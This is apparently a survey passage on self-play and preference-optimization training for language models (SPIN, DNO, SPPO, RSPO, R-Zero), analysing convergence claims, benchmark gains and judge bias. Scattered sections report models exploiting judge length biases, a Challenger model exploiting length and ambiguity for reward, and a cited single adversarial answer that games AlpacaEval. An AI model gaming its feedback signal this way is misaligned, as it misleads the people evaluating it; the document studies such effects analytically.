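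The benchmarks use different prompts, so they test this only indirectly. The theorems do not cover prompts outside the training distribution, where two models that both match $p_{\text{data}}$ could still behave differently. But if convergence to $p_{\text{data}}$ explains the benchmark gains, methods that converge should gain about equally. In *SPACE*, SPIN and SPACE ended 3.9 points apart on Mistral-7B, and 11.3 points apart on GSM8K, so either at least one method did not converge or the scores depend on something other than convergence.

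The original SPIN run started from Zephyr-7B after SFT on the full UltraChat200k dataset. Ideal SFT would have left the model at $p_{\text{data}}$, where SPIN has nothing to improve. The 5-point gain therefore means that SFT had not reached $p_{\text{data}}$, that SPIN moved the model away from $p_{\text{data}}$ in a way that raised benchmark scores, or both.

More SFT did not produce the same gain for Chen and colleagues. After they trained Zephyr-7B for another full pass over UltraChat200k, its average fell from 58.14 to 57.23. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SFT on the same dataset raised Zephyr-7B's average from 38.56 to 42.01, higher than any SPIN iteration in that paper. The results differ most on GSM8K, where the score fell by 0.9 points in the first case and rose by 16.4 in the second. Because the SFT results vary so much, it is hard to say whether self-play beats SFT or by how much.

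Li and colleagues found that after three iterations, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of SFT's on all three models. This would be expected if both methods had converged, but equal scores are weak evidence of equal distributions. Two models can answer the same share of multiple-choice questions correctly and still write very different responses.

*SPACE* reports that its method, with 50,000 demonstrations, beat SFT with up to 400,000 examples, and that SFT's gains levelled off as the data grew. But the set of 400,000 examples contains each of the 200,000 demonstrations twice, so the increase from 200,000 to 400,000 tests the effect of a second pass over the same data, not the value of more demonstrations.

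### Why does SPACE need more than one iteration?

Minimizing the SPACE loss exactly would bring the policy to $p_{\text{data}}$ in one iteration, and further iterations would leave it unchanged. In the runs on Mistral-7B, the average score was 50.18 after the first iteration and rose to 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and 52.43 in later ones. So either the first iteration did not reach $p_{\text{data}}$, or later iterations moved the policy away from it while improving the scores.

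An experiment in *SPACE* suggests that incomplete training, though an obvious explanation, is not the full one. Training for more epochs on the data from the first iteration raised the score at first, but the score then levelled off below what the second iteration reached. Chen and colleagues found the same for SPIN. If too few gradient steps had been the only problem, longer training should have matched the second iteration's score.

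*SPACE* attributes the plateau to the model's old answers, which no longer provide a useful contrast once the model has improved. In the theorem, old answers work as well as new ones, but they may not with finite data, because a classifier learns little about the details of $p_{\text{data}}$ from answers that are easy to recognize as the model's own. Fresh answers can be more informative, so repeated iterations may help for a reason the convergence theorem does not cover.

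More answers from the same model helped less. After the first iteration, SPACE's average was 50.18 with one generated answer per demonstration, 51.25 with three, and 51.06 with seven. By the third iteration, the three averages were within 0.1 points of each other, so a shortage of model answers was at most a temporary limit. The number of demonstrations stayed at 50,000 throughout, with only one per prompt.

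### How to measure the distance directly

The simplest way to test for convergence without benchmarks is to measure the average log-likelihood of demonstrations that the model has not seen. By the equation for rewards, the change in this average from one iteration to the next gives the change in KL divergence. The runs on Mistral-7B used only 50,000 of the roughly 200,000 demonstrations in UltraChat200k, so the rest could be used for this test. They could not be used for Zephyr-7B, because it had already trained on them.

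Another option is to train a separate classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers. If its accuracy on a balanced set of new examples is 75%, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.5. If the model's distribution equals $p_{\text{data}}$, no classifier can do better than 50% except by chance. Accuracy near 50% would be weaker evidence, because a better classifier might still find a difference. Scores such as MAUVE compare two collections of text using a language model's internal representations. They don't require training a classifier for each comparison, but they depend on what those representations capture.

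Chen and colleagues, *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* report no such test on unseen demonstrations. Their likelihood and reward curves are the closest to one, but these are measured on the training data.

UltraChat would allow an even stronger test because language models wrote its answers. With access to the same models and settings, researchers could sample hundreds of answers to one prompt and compare their distribution with the trained model's. This would show whether the trained model reproduces the full range of answers in $p_{\text{data}}$, which researchers cannot tell from a single demonstration per prompt.

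## Language model runs that optimize preferences

In most runs, preference-based self-play raised benchmark win rates over three or four iterations. When Tang and colleagues continued SPPO for nine iterations, its length-controlled win rate peaked at the third iteration. Win rates do not measure the duality gap, but some comparisons between trained models give a lower bound on it.

### An independent run of DNO

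Rosset and colleagues tested the practical version of DNO on one base model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They took about 64,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset and used a different third in each of three iterations.

In each iteration, the current model (the student) writes five answers to every prompt. GPT-4o, the teacher, writes a sixth, called the gold response, and then scores all six side by side from 0 to 6. Each answer that scores at least 5 is paired, as the winner, with every answer that scored at least two points lower. A one-point difference is enough when the student's answer beats the teacher's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. The model then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss and $\beta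 = 0.1$, along with some pairs from earlier iterations (look-back).

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed opponent's. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and tested against two opponents, GPT-4o itself and the older GPT-4-0613.

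| | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, length-controlled wins against GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama, length-controlled wins against GPT-4-0613 | 49.6% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 70.2% |
| Llama, average characters per answer | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral, length-controlled wins against GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral, length-controlled wins against GPT-4-0613 | 18.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
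| Mistral, average characters per answer | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

DNO's gains therefore carry over to other base models. The tuned Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is nearly nine times as large and won 41.4% against GPT-4o. Mistral's slight fall against GPT-4-0613 after the second iteration could be due to chance, since its raw win rate fell by 2.3 points, about one standard error of the difference.

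The growth in length is harder to dismiss, since Mistral's answers became more than five times as long and nothing in the rating step discouraged this. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and some were cut off.

Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the annotator with larger open models. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the small Llama model scored 40.1% against GPT-4o, which was 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o as annotator. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model scored 16.4%, 14.3% and 16.3% in successive iterations, so all of its improvement came in the first iteration.

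### Ablations that depend on the length adjustment

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure in a separate set of runs on Llama. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

| Variant | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% / 41.8% | 69.5% / 64.2% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% / 40.9% | 55.4% / 66.2% | 2,648 |
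| Teacher always wins (SPIN-style) | 35.2% / 42.0% | 50.3% / 66.8% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% / 38.6% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% / 41.6% | 50.1% / 67.5% | 2,489 |

Every change lowers the length-controlled score, by 6 to 9 points against GPT-4o and by 9 to 19 against GPT-4-0613. On the raw scores, however, three of the four variants are within a point of the full procedure against GPT-4o and beat it against GPT-4-0613.

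The length adjustment accounts for most of this disagreement. It normally lowers the score of a model that writes long answers. Here it raised the score of the variant with the longest answers by 5 points against GPT-4-0613 and lowered that of the variant with the shortest answers by 17. This could happen if the full procedure's longest answers tended to lose, for example because the token limit cut them off. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the adjustment for answers this long.

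The evidence for look-back is somewhat better. The variant without it started from an SFT model, so the fair comparison is a full run from the same starting point. Removing look-back lowered all four win rates in that comparison, although the two raw win rates fell by only 3.5 and 1.9 points.

The SPIN-style rule may also do worse over time because it mislabels more pairs as the student improves. In the main Llama run, the student's average rating started 1.6 points below the teacher's, and by the third iteration it was 0.3 points above.

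Differences between runs are nearly as large as the effects of these changes. Three versions of the full procedure, all with a two-point margin, scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7% against GPT-4o. The lowest score came from a separate pipeline with at most 2,000 training steps per iteration. Switching between two learning rates alone shifted win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

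Changing the number of answers per prompt between one, three, five and seven made little difference to the final score, which stayed between 43.9% and 46.0% although the number of training pairs rose from about 6,700 to 69,000. If the gains came from approximating DNO's exact update more closely, more samples should help.

### Where practical DNO departs from its theory

The DPO loss treats each winner as certain, which corresponds to a label of 1, but DNO's exact label never exceeds 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify the loss by multiplying the win rates and the regularization coefficient by the same constant, which moves the labels closer to 1 without changing the exact update. If the win rates of two responses differ by 0.3, the constant must be about 10 for the label to reach 0.95. With a rescaled coefficient of 0.1, as in these runs, the exact update would then multiply the ratio of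 the two responses' probabilities by about $6 \times 10^{12}$. A single pass over the training pairs is very unlikely to change a model that much.

DNO uses only pairs with a large difference in quality, to keep the constant from becoming too large. It selects these pairs by rubric score, which is not a win probability. GPT-4o might prefer an answer with a two-point lead 70% of the time or 99% of the time, and Tsai and colleagues did not measure which. In a separate sweep, raising the minimum margin from one point to five changed the final score by at most 2.4 points.

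GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were answers to rate, and those prompts contributed no pairs. The teacher's gold response always came last in the list, so any position bias in GPT-4o's ratings systematically helped or hurt the teacher.

The samples also become outdated within an iteration, because the student generates its answers once, at the start, and then changes with every gradient step. In Mistral's first iteration, 63,978 pairs in batches of 32 gave about 2,000 steps, all on answers from the starting model.

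DNO's convergence guarantee applies to a mixture of policies that Tsai and colleagues did not evaluate. After three updates, this mixture consists of the initial policy and the first two trained policies, but not the final model. Its expected raw win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of those three policies' win rates, so it cannot exceed the best of them. For Llama against GPT-4o, the average is 41.1%, compared with 48.3% for the final model. The mixture's advantage is that an adaptive opponent would find it harder to exploit, which a benchmark with a fixed opponent does not measure.

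### SPPO over three iterations and nine

Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, with the small preference model PairRM as the judge. The length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 against GPT-4 Turbo started at 17.1% and rose to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% after successive iterations. The win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also increased at every iteration, from 22.9% to 38.8% overall. In the same setup on Mistral, iterative DPO peaked at 24.2% in its second iteration, and iterative IPO peaked at 23.8% in its first.

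Scores on other benchmarks improved less steadily. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 before finishing at 7.59. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning peaked in the second iteration.

An ablation casts doubt on whether SPPO succeeds because it fits win rates accurately. Wu and colleagues normally estimate a response's win rate by comparing it with five sampled responses, including itself. In the ablation, they used only the best and worst of the five. If PairRM prefers the best response to the worst 90% of the time, the best response's estimated win rate is 70%, the average of that 90% and the 50% from comparing it with itself. Despite these crude estimates, the final score was 28.3%, almost the same as with all five responses.

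Tang and colleagues reran SPPO on Mistral and continued to nine iterations:

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 6 | Iteration 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled wins | 26.4% | 29.2% | 28.0% | 24.5% |
| Raw wins | 24.0% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Average length | 1,802 | 2,051 | 2,435 | 3,402 |

A developer who watched only the raw win rate would have stopped three iterations later than one who watched the length-controlled rate, and neither would have seen the score stabilize.

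The theory allows the last policy to circle the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. A cycle would eventually bring back earlier behaviour, but the answers grew longer in every iteration, which suggests a different cause for the decline. Tang and colleagues attribute it to over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the feedback signal. If PairRM slightly favours long answers, SPPO amplifies that bias. With SPPO's step size of 1,000, a response that wins 52% of the time gets a target log-ratio of 20, which means multiplying its probability by about 500 million.

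### Penalties toward a reference model

After three iterations on Mistral, RSPO with KL penalties in both directions reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for SPPO. With a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ alone, RSPO reached 43.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, and 51.8% on Gemma-2-2B-IT, compared with 50.5%. On all three models, RSPO scored lower than SPPO in the first iteration but higher in the third, and its scores were still rising at that point.

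The comparison somewhat favours RSPO, because Tang and colleagues tuned its penalty for each base model but ran SPPO with its default settings. The tuning had a sizeable effect on Mistral, where reducing the weight of one of the two penalties from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the final score from 35.4% to 32.2%.

The penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ also made answers more varied. Tang and colleagues measured the overlap among 16 answers to the same prompt using self-BLEU. Over three iterations, the score rose from 0.751 to 0.758 under SPPO and fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the penalty.

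RSPO's theorem describes convergence to a regularized equilibrium, but this probably does not explain the gain. In practice, the loss penalizes the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference, with weight $w$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that an exactly trained policy stops changing when, apart from a normalizing constant,

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\eta}{w}\Big(P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12\Big)$$

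This is the regularized equilibrium with $\tau = w/\eta$. If Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's step size of 1,000, their weight of 0.5 gives a $\tau$ of only 0.0005. At that equilibrium, a response that wins 51% of the time has its probability multiplied by nearly 500 million relative to the reference, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy. In the first iteration, it shrinks every target by a third. The benefit more likely comes from how the penalty changes the course of short, incomplete training.

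MPO, which periodically replaces its reference model, also improved throughout its runs. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B model for three rounds on prompts about safety. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the SFT model's in 51.8% of comparisons after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third, while the share of losses fell from 21.7% to 9.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, so the last gain would be eight questions. Scores from a separate harmfulness model also improved steadily on two larger prompt sets.

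Wang and colleagues got worse results when they kept the reference fixed, which is consistent with the theory that a fixed reference leads to a different equilibrium. But a fixed reference also limits how far a model can move in a short run, so it would probably worsen results even if neither version came close to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension. A single score may describe such preferences well, in which case the test provides little evidence about whether a game is needed.

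They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on general prompts. Its average score on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, with the best result in the last round.

### INPO and ONPO in one setup

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods, using one 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge for all four. The table gives the final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

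| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

The INPO result has some outside support because Tsai and colleagues cite a published score of 42.6% for INPO on a Llama-3-8B SFT model. Zhang and colleagues describe three iterations as typical, but final scores alone do not show whether a method peaked earlier.

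The ONPO paper describes ONPO's lead over INPO as consistent with its faster theoretical convergence. However, ONPO's step size in the sensitivity tests was between 67 and 200, while its theorems allow at most 1/2. Over a short run, ONPO's update also resembles a larger step, because the final policy counts the latest win rates twice, once through the update to an auxiliary policy and again as a forecast. After three exact updates, ONPO has applied four sets of win rates, whereas the plain multiplicative update has applied three. Comparing ONPO with INPO at several step sizes would show how much of the lead comes from this larger effective step.

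### Win rates against a fixed opponent

If a policy scores below 50% against any one opponent, that is evidence that the policy is not an equilibrium. GPT-4o beats the final DNO-trained Mistral model in 81.5% of raw comparisons. Under the judge used in those comparisons, the model's duality gap is therefore at least 0.63. This bound does not apply if the game allows only policies a 7-billion-parameter network can produce, since GPT-4o may not be one of them.

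A score above 50% proves much less, because a different opponent might still beat the policy. In the earlier game where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that always answers A always beats an opponent that answers B but always loses to one that answers C.

A model can score high without being trained through a game. Tsai and colleagues note that SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

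The choice of judge is another problem, because in the main DNO runs GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, rated the training answers, judged the benchmark and served as one of the opponents. A model could therefore score higher by writing more like GPT-4o without becoming more useful. Tsai and colleagues cite Dawei Li and colleagues (2026) on "preference leakage", the tendency of judges to favour models trained on data from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge and the data generator were the same model, and 3% to 9% when they belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't simply be subtracted from DNO's gains.

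Judges can also fail completely. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who wrote one adversarial response, submitted it as the answer to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. This shows that a very high win rate is possible without any useful answers, though it does not mean that DNO or SPPO models cheat in this way.

### A lower limit on the duality gap

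Wu and colleagues published a more informative comparison, in which PairRM judged eleven models against one another. Each successive SPPO model beat its predecessor, with win rates of 65.1%, 59.5% and 57.7%. As in the three-response example, these wins do not show that the policies approach the equilibrium.

The strongest opponent in the group gives a lower bound on each model's duality gap. That opponent was the third-iteration IPO model in every case.

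| Model | Strongest rival wins | Duality gap is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 80.9% | 0.62 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 71.9% | 0.44 |
| SPPO, iteration 2 | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| SPPO, iteration 3 | 55.2% | 0.10 |

The falling lower limit is encouraging, but the true gap could be much larger, because nobody trained these rivals specifically to beat SPPO. A later model, RSPO, already raises the lower limit for the last row to 0.14. In tests by Tang and colleagues, it beat the third SPPO model 57% of the time under PairRM. RSPO only tied with SimPO.

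No other model in the group beat the IPO model, but it did poorly under a different judge. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 20.1%, compared with 28.5% for SPPO. Its answers averaged 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited a length bias in PairRM. A policy can therefore come closer to the equilibrium of its training game while becoming worse by another standard.

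A stricter test would freeze the final policy and train a rival to beat it under the same judge. If the rival won 65% of comparisons, the duality gap would be at least 0.3. If several serious attempts won only about half, that would be evidence of equilibrium, though incomplete. The main experiments in these papers do not include such a rival. Zhang and colleagues use the duality gap in their theorems, and Wang and colleagues plot it for Kuhn poker. The test should be practical, since a full DNO run took Tsai and colleagues 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs.

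### Are the judges' preferences cyclic?

If one score per response explains a judge's preferences, the preference game has the same solution as maximizing that score. The case for using a game therefore depends on how often real judges have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

GPT-4o scores each answer individually, so the training data in the DNO runs cannot contain cycles among the answers to one prompt, even if GPT-4o would have produced cycles when comparing the answers in pairs. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how DNO handles cyclic preferences.

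The eleven models that Wu and colleagues compared form a consistent ranking under PairRM, although PairRM can produce cycles because it compares answers directly. The win rates also closely fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. Adding the log-odds at each step from the original Mistral model through the three SPPO models to the last IPO model predicts that the IPO model beats the original 82.2% of the time. The measured rate is 80.9%.

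However, consistent rankings of whole models do not rule out cycles among the answers to a single prompt, because averaging over prompts can hide them. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on half of the prompts, and all three results reverse on the other half, every average win rate is 50%.

There is also indirect evidence against a single score. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Ye and colleagues (2024), who trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same base model and data. The pairwise model was more accurate across different base models. Cycles in the preferences could explain the difference, but a model may also judge more accurately when it sees both answers together, even if the preferences are consistent.

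A study could measure cyclic preferences directly by having the judge compare every pair among three answers to the same prompt and counting how often the results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each pair would need repeated comparisons in both orders, because noise also produces cycles. Choosing each winner at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

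## Language model runs on synthetic instructions and repeated self-training

Synthetic instructions often differ measurably from real requests, but moderate differences have done little harm to the models trained on them. Repeated self-training has caused more problems. When one copy of a model wrote questions and another learned from its own majority answers, scores peaked within three rounds and then fell. Newer systems have kept improving for five or ten rounds, most with help from human data or other models.

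### Comparing generated instructions with a target task

Measuring query shift requires a sample of the instructions that the model should serve. Benchmarks offer such samples, and *Ada-Instruct* (Cui and Wang, 2023) used several to test Self-Instruct. Starting from ten example problems, Self-Instruct produced nothing longer than 100 tokens for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, or 60 tokens for GSM8K, although real problems in both sets can be longer. Using GPT-4o as the generator did not solve this length problem. Ada-Instruct instead fine-tunes an open model on the ten examples and samples new instructions from it. The lengths of these instructions followed those of the real problems.

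Evol-Instruct, in which a model repeatedly rewrites instructions to make them more complex, does produce long instructions. Cui and Wang compared their content with a target task by turning each instruction into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and plotting the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE. For MBPP, another set of Python problems, Ada-Instruct's instructions covered the same region of the plot as the real problems, while Evol-Instruct's visibly deviated from it.

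That deviation did little harm to the trained model. Code Llama 13B solved 43.3% of HumanEval before training, 47.0% after training on 10,000 Self-Instruct examples and 65.2% after training on 10,000 from Ada-Instruct. A version trained on nearly eight times as many Evol-Instruct examples reached 64.0%. Cui and Wang also trained a model on instructions patterned after MBPP, another Python benchmark, and it scored 60.4% on HumanEval. That is 4.8 points lower than the Ada-Instruct model trained for HumanEval, a much smaller difference than the 18.2 points between Ada-Instruct and Self-Instruct.

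The evidence that example length itself matters is weak. A model trained on 5,000 Ada-Instruct examples of all lengths scored 61.0% on HumanEval, compared with 57.9% for one trained only on examples shorter than 90 tokens. That is a difference of five problems out of 164, which could easily be due to chance.

### A deliberate mismatch

In *CodecLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the mismatch. In their system, a strong model labels each sample instruction with a use case and the skills it requires, then writes new instructions for each label. To create a mismatch, they kept only a random subset of the labels and held the total number of instructions constant. With 20% of the labels, for example, the strong model wrote five times as many instructions for each.

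They then measured how often a trained LLaMA-7B model won or tied against Gemini-Pro, which wrote the data. The score rose as they kept more labels, but once they kept at least 60% of them, it was close to the score with all of them. With every label, the model won or tied 79.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Self-Instruct. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 218 instructions. At that size, a score near 80% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the test could easily miss a small loss from dropping labels.

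In theory, this mismatch is severe. If each label covers a separate and equally common kind of request, dropping 40% of them makes the query shift infinite and the total variation distance 0.4. Gan and Liu's bound would then allow the error rate to rise by 40 percentage points. The actual loss was far smaller, presumably because the model generalized from the remaining labels. Random removal makes such generalization relatively easy, since it may drop a label for debugging Python but keep one for writing Python. The experiment does not show what happens when a whole field, such as medicine, is missing.

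### What similarity scores can show

Data regenerated from a released chat model would naturally be compared with the model's original training data, but developers seldom publish that data. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues studied, only OLMo 2 came with its training corpus. They used MAUVE to compare 10,000 examples from each dataset. The regenerated safety queries had the similarity score of 0.455 mentioned earlier, and the responses scored 0.646.

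Despite this moderate similarity, the substitute worked as well as the original. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on unrelated tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the mix. The model then gave harmful responses 0.50% of the time with the substitute, 0.60% with the original data and 0.95% with no safety data. Their rewriting of unsafe responses explains only part of this result, because the rate with unprocessed substitute data was 0.55%.

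However, similarity poorly predicted which public dataset would work. AEGIS and BeaverTails had nearly equal query similarity scores (0.316 and 0.309), and BeaverTails had the higher response similarity score. Yet the rate of harmful responses rose to 2.53% with AEGIS and 14.01% with BeaverTails.

A MAUVE score also doesn't estimate the query shift. It groups embeddings into clusters and compares each dataset with mixtures of the two, so a topic missing from one dataset adds only a finite penalty. Suppose 10% of users' requests are medical, and the synthetic set has no medical requests but otherwise matches users' requests. The KL divergence from users' requests to an even mixture of the two sets is then 0.02, while the query shift is infinite.

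A fixed embedding maps each instruction to one vector but may map different instructions to the same vector, so the KL divergence between two distributions of embeddings is never larger than that between the underlying distributions of instructions. With enough samples, a clear difference in embeddings is evidence of query shift, but similar embeddings do not rule it out.

A t-SNE plot is even weaker evidence. The method is designed to keep near neighbours together, which distorts the density of groups and the distances between them. Two overlapping clouds can contain the same topics in very different proportions. A rare type of request may be only a few dots, so its absence is easy to miss.

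### Diversity is not coverage

Papers on synthetic instructions more often report diversity, which can be measured without a target for comparison. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) embeds 10,000 instructions from each dataset and calculates diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Evol-Instruct scores 0.88. Magpie, which gives a chat model only the template that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model write the request, scores 0.92. WildChat, which involves much more human effort, scores 0.93.

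For vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity over many pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. The diversity score therefore measures how far a dataset's mean lies from zero, not which topics the dataset contains. Suppose all instructions on a topic have the same embedding, and the embeddings for writing, coding and medicine are at right angles to one another. If users' requests are 60% writing, 30% coding and 10% medicine, their diversity is 0.54. A synthetic set with 10% writing, 60% coding and 30% medicine has the same diversity, but the query shift is 0.76.

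In the same paper, a language model rated the instructions for quality and difficulty, and generally scored the synthetic ones higher than the human ones on both. This may make the synthetic instructions good training material, but it is also a sign of query shift, because real users ask many easy and badly worded questions.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same diversity figures alongside average downstream test scores of 24.15 for Magpie and 20.36 for Evol-Instruct. Magpie is the more diverse set and scored higher, but the two sets differ in many other ways, so the scores do not show how much diversity matters.

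A more direct test is to replace the synthetic instructions with human ones while a model still writes the answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that data made this way beat several Magpie datasets on Llama-3.1-8B. On OLMo-2-13B, it did better in the first turn of a conversation but fell slightly behind one Magpie dataset overall, which could be because that dataset includes multi-turn conversations. Human instructions are still useful, but their advantage depends on the model and the test.

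### Models that grade their own answers

In a single round of training, errors in the instructions or answers enter the model once. Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats the process. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the model answers prompts generated from a seed dataset, scores its own answers, and then trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The paper warns that this can reinforce the model's biases as a judge.

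A model's written evaluation of a response can disagree with the log-probability used as the reward in Fu and colleagues' theory. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares the model's written judgments with the reward implied by its probabilities, as in DPO. In ordinary self-rewarding models, the two often ranked answers differently. The paper's method trains the model to make the two agree, and their agreement rose over the iterations. Since both signals come from the same model, they can agree on a wrong answer.

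Repeated training can also improve the judge itself. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains judges for tasks that involve images, using synthetic pairs of answers. The first iteration raised scores on two outside benchmarks by about 10% on average, but later iterations added only about 3% each. The share of generated pairs that passed the filter for training rose from 19% initially to 43% by the fourth iteration.

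### One model writes the questions, another answers them

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the seed prompts as well. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward before penalties is

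$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|$$

The reward is highest when half of the answers match. This is meant to favour questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, but $\hat p$ measures agreement, not correctness, so an ambiguous question can also earn a high reward. A penalty discourages similarly worded questions in the same batch.

After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The Solver then trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Both models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards.

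The table shows average mathematics scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 42.6, and label accuracy as judged by Gemini. In the second version, a single model plays both roles.

| Round | Score, two models | Label accuracy | Score, one model | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

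Most of the gain came in the first round. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in that round, and larger models peaked later. The peak round also varies between runs. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked in the second round.

### Why the scores fell

Labels became less accurate partly because the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The first-round Solver answered 59% of the first set correctly but 47% of the third. VentureBeat reported that Huang acknowledged that the decline in label quality is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

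The same test shows how much the Solver could still learn from its own majority vote:

| Questions from | Solver before the round | Solver after the round | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

Both sets of label accuracies fall steadily, but these are higher than Gemini's, so the level depends on the reference model or the sample of questions. In every round, the majority was right more often than a single answer, so training toward it could still raise accuracy, much as the theory of sharpening describes. The majority's margin shrank from 31 points in the first round to 16 and 18 in the next two. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the small fall in the second round may be chance.

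Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline. They say that the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when its labels were still 70.6% accurate, while the larger model improved on labels that were 48.8% accurate. But the 70.6% figure comes from the round in which the small model's score peaked. In the next round, when its score fell, its labels were 53.4% accurate, only slightly better than the larger model's 48.8%. This still suggests that no single accuracy threshold triggers the decline, but the contrast is much weaker than the one they report.

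Loss of variety is another likely cause. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions, which fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts naturally contain more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the Challenger had learned to exploit length.

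*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, both within and between rounds. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can count as different even if the same equations solve both. The Challenger can also reuse the previous round's questions without penalty.

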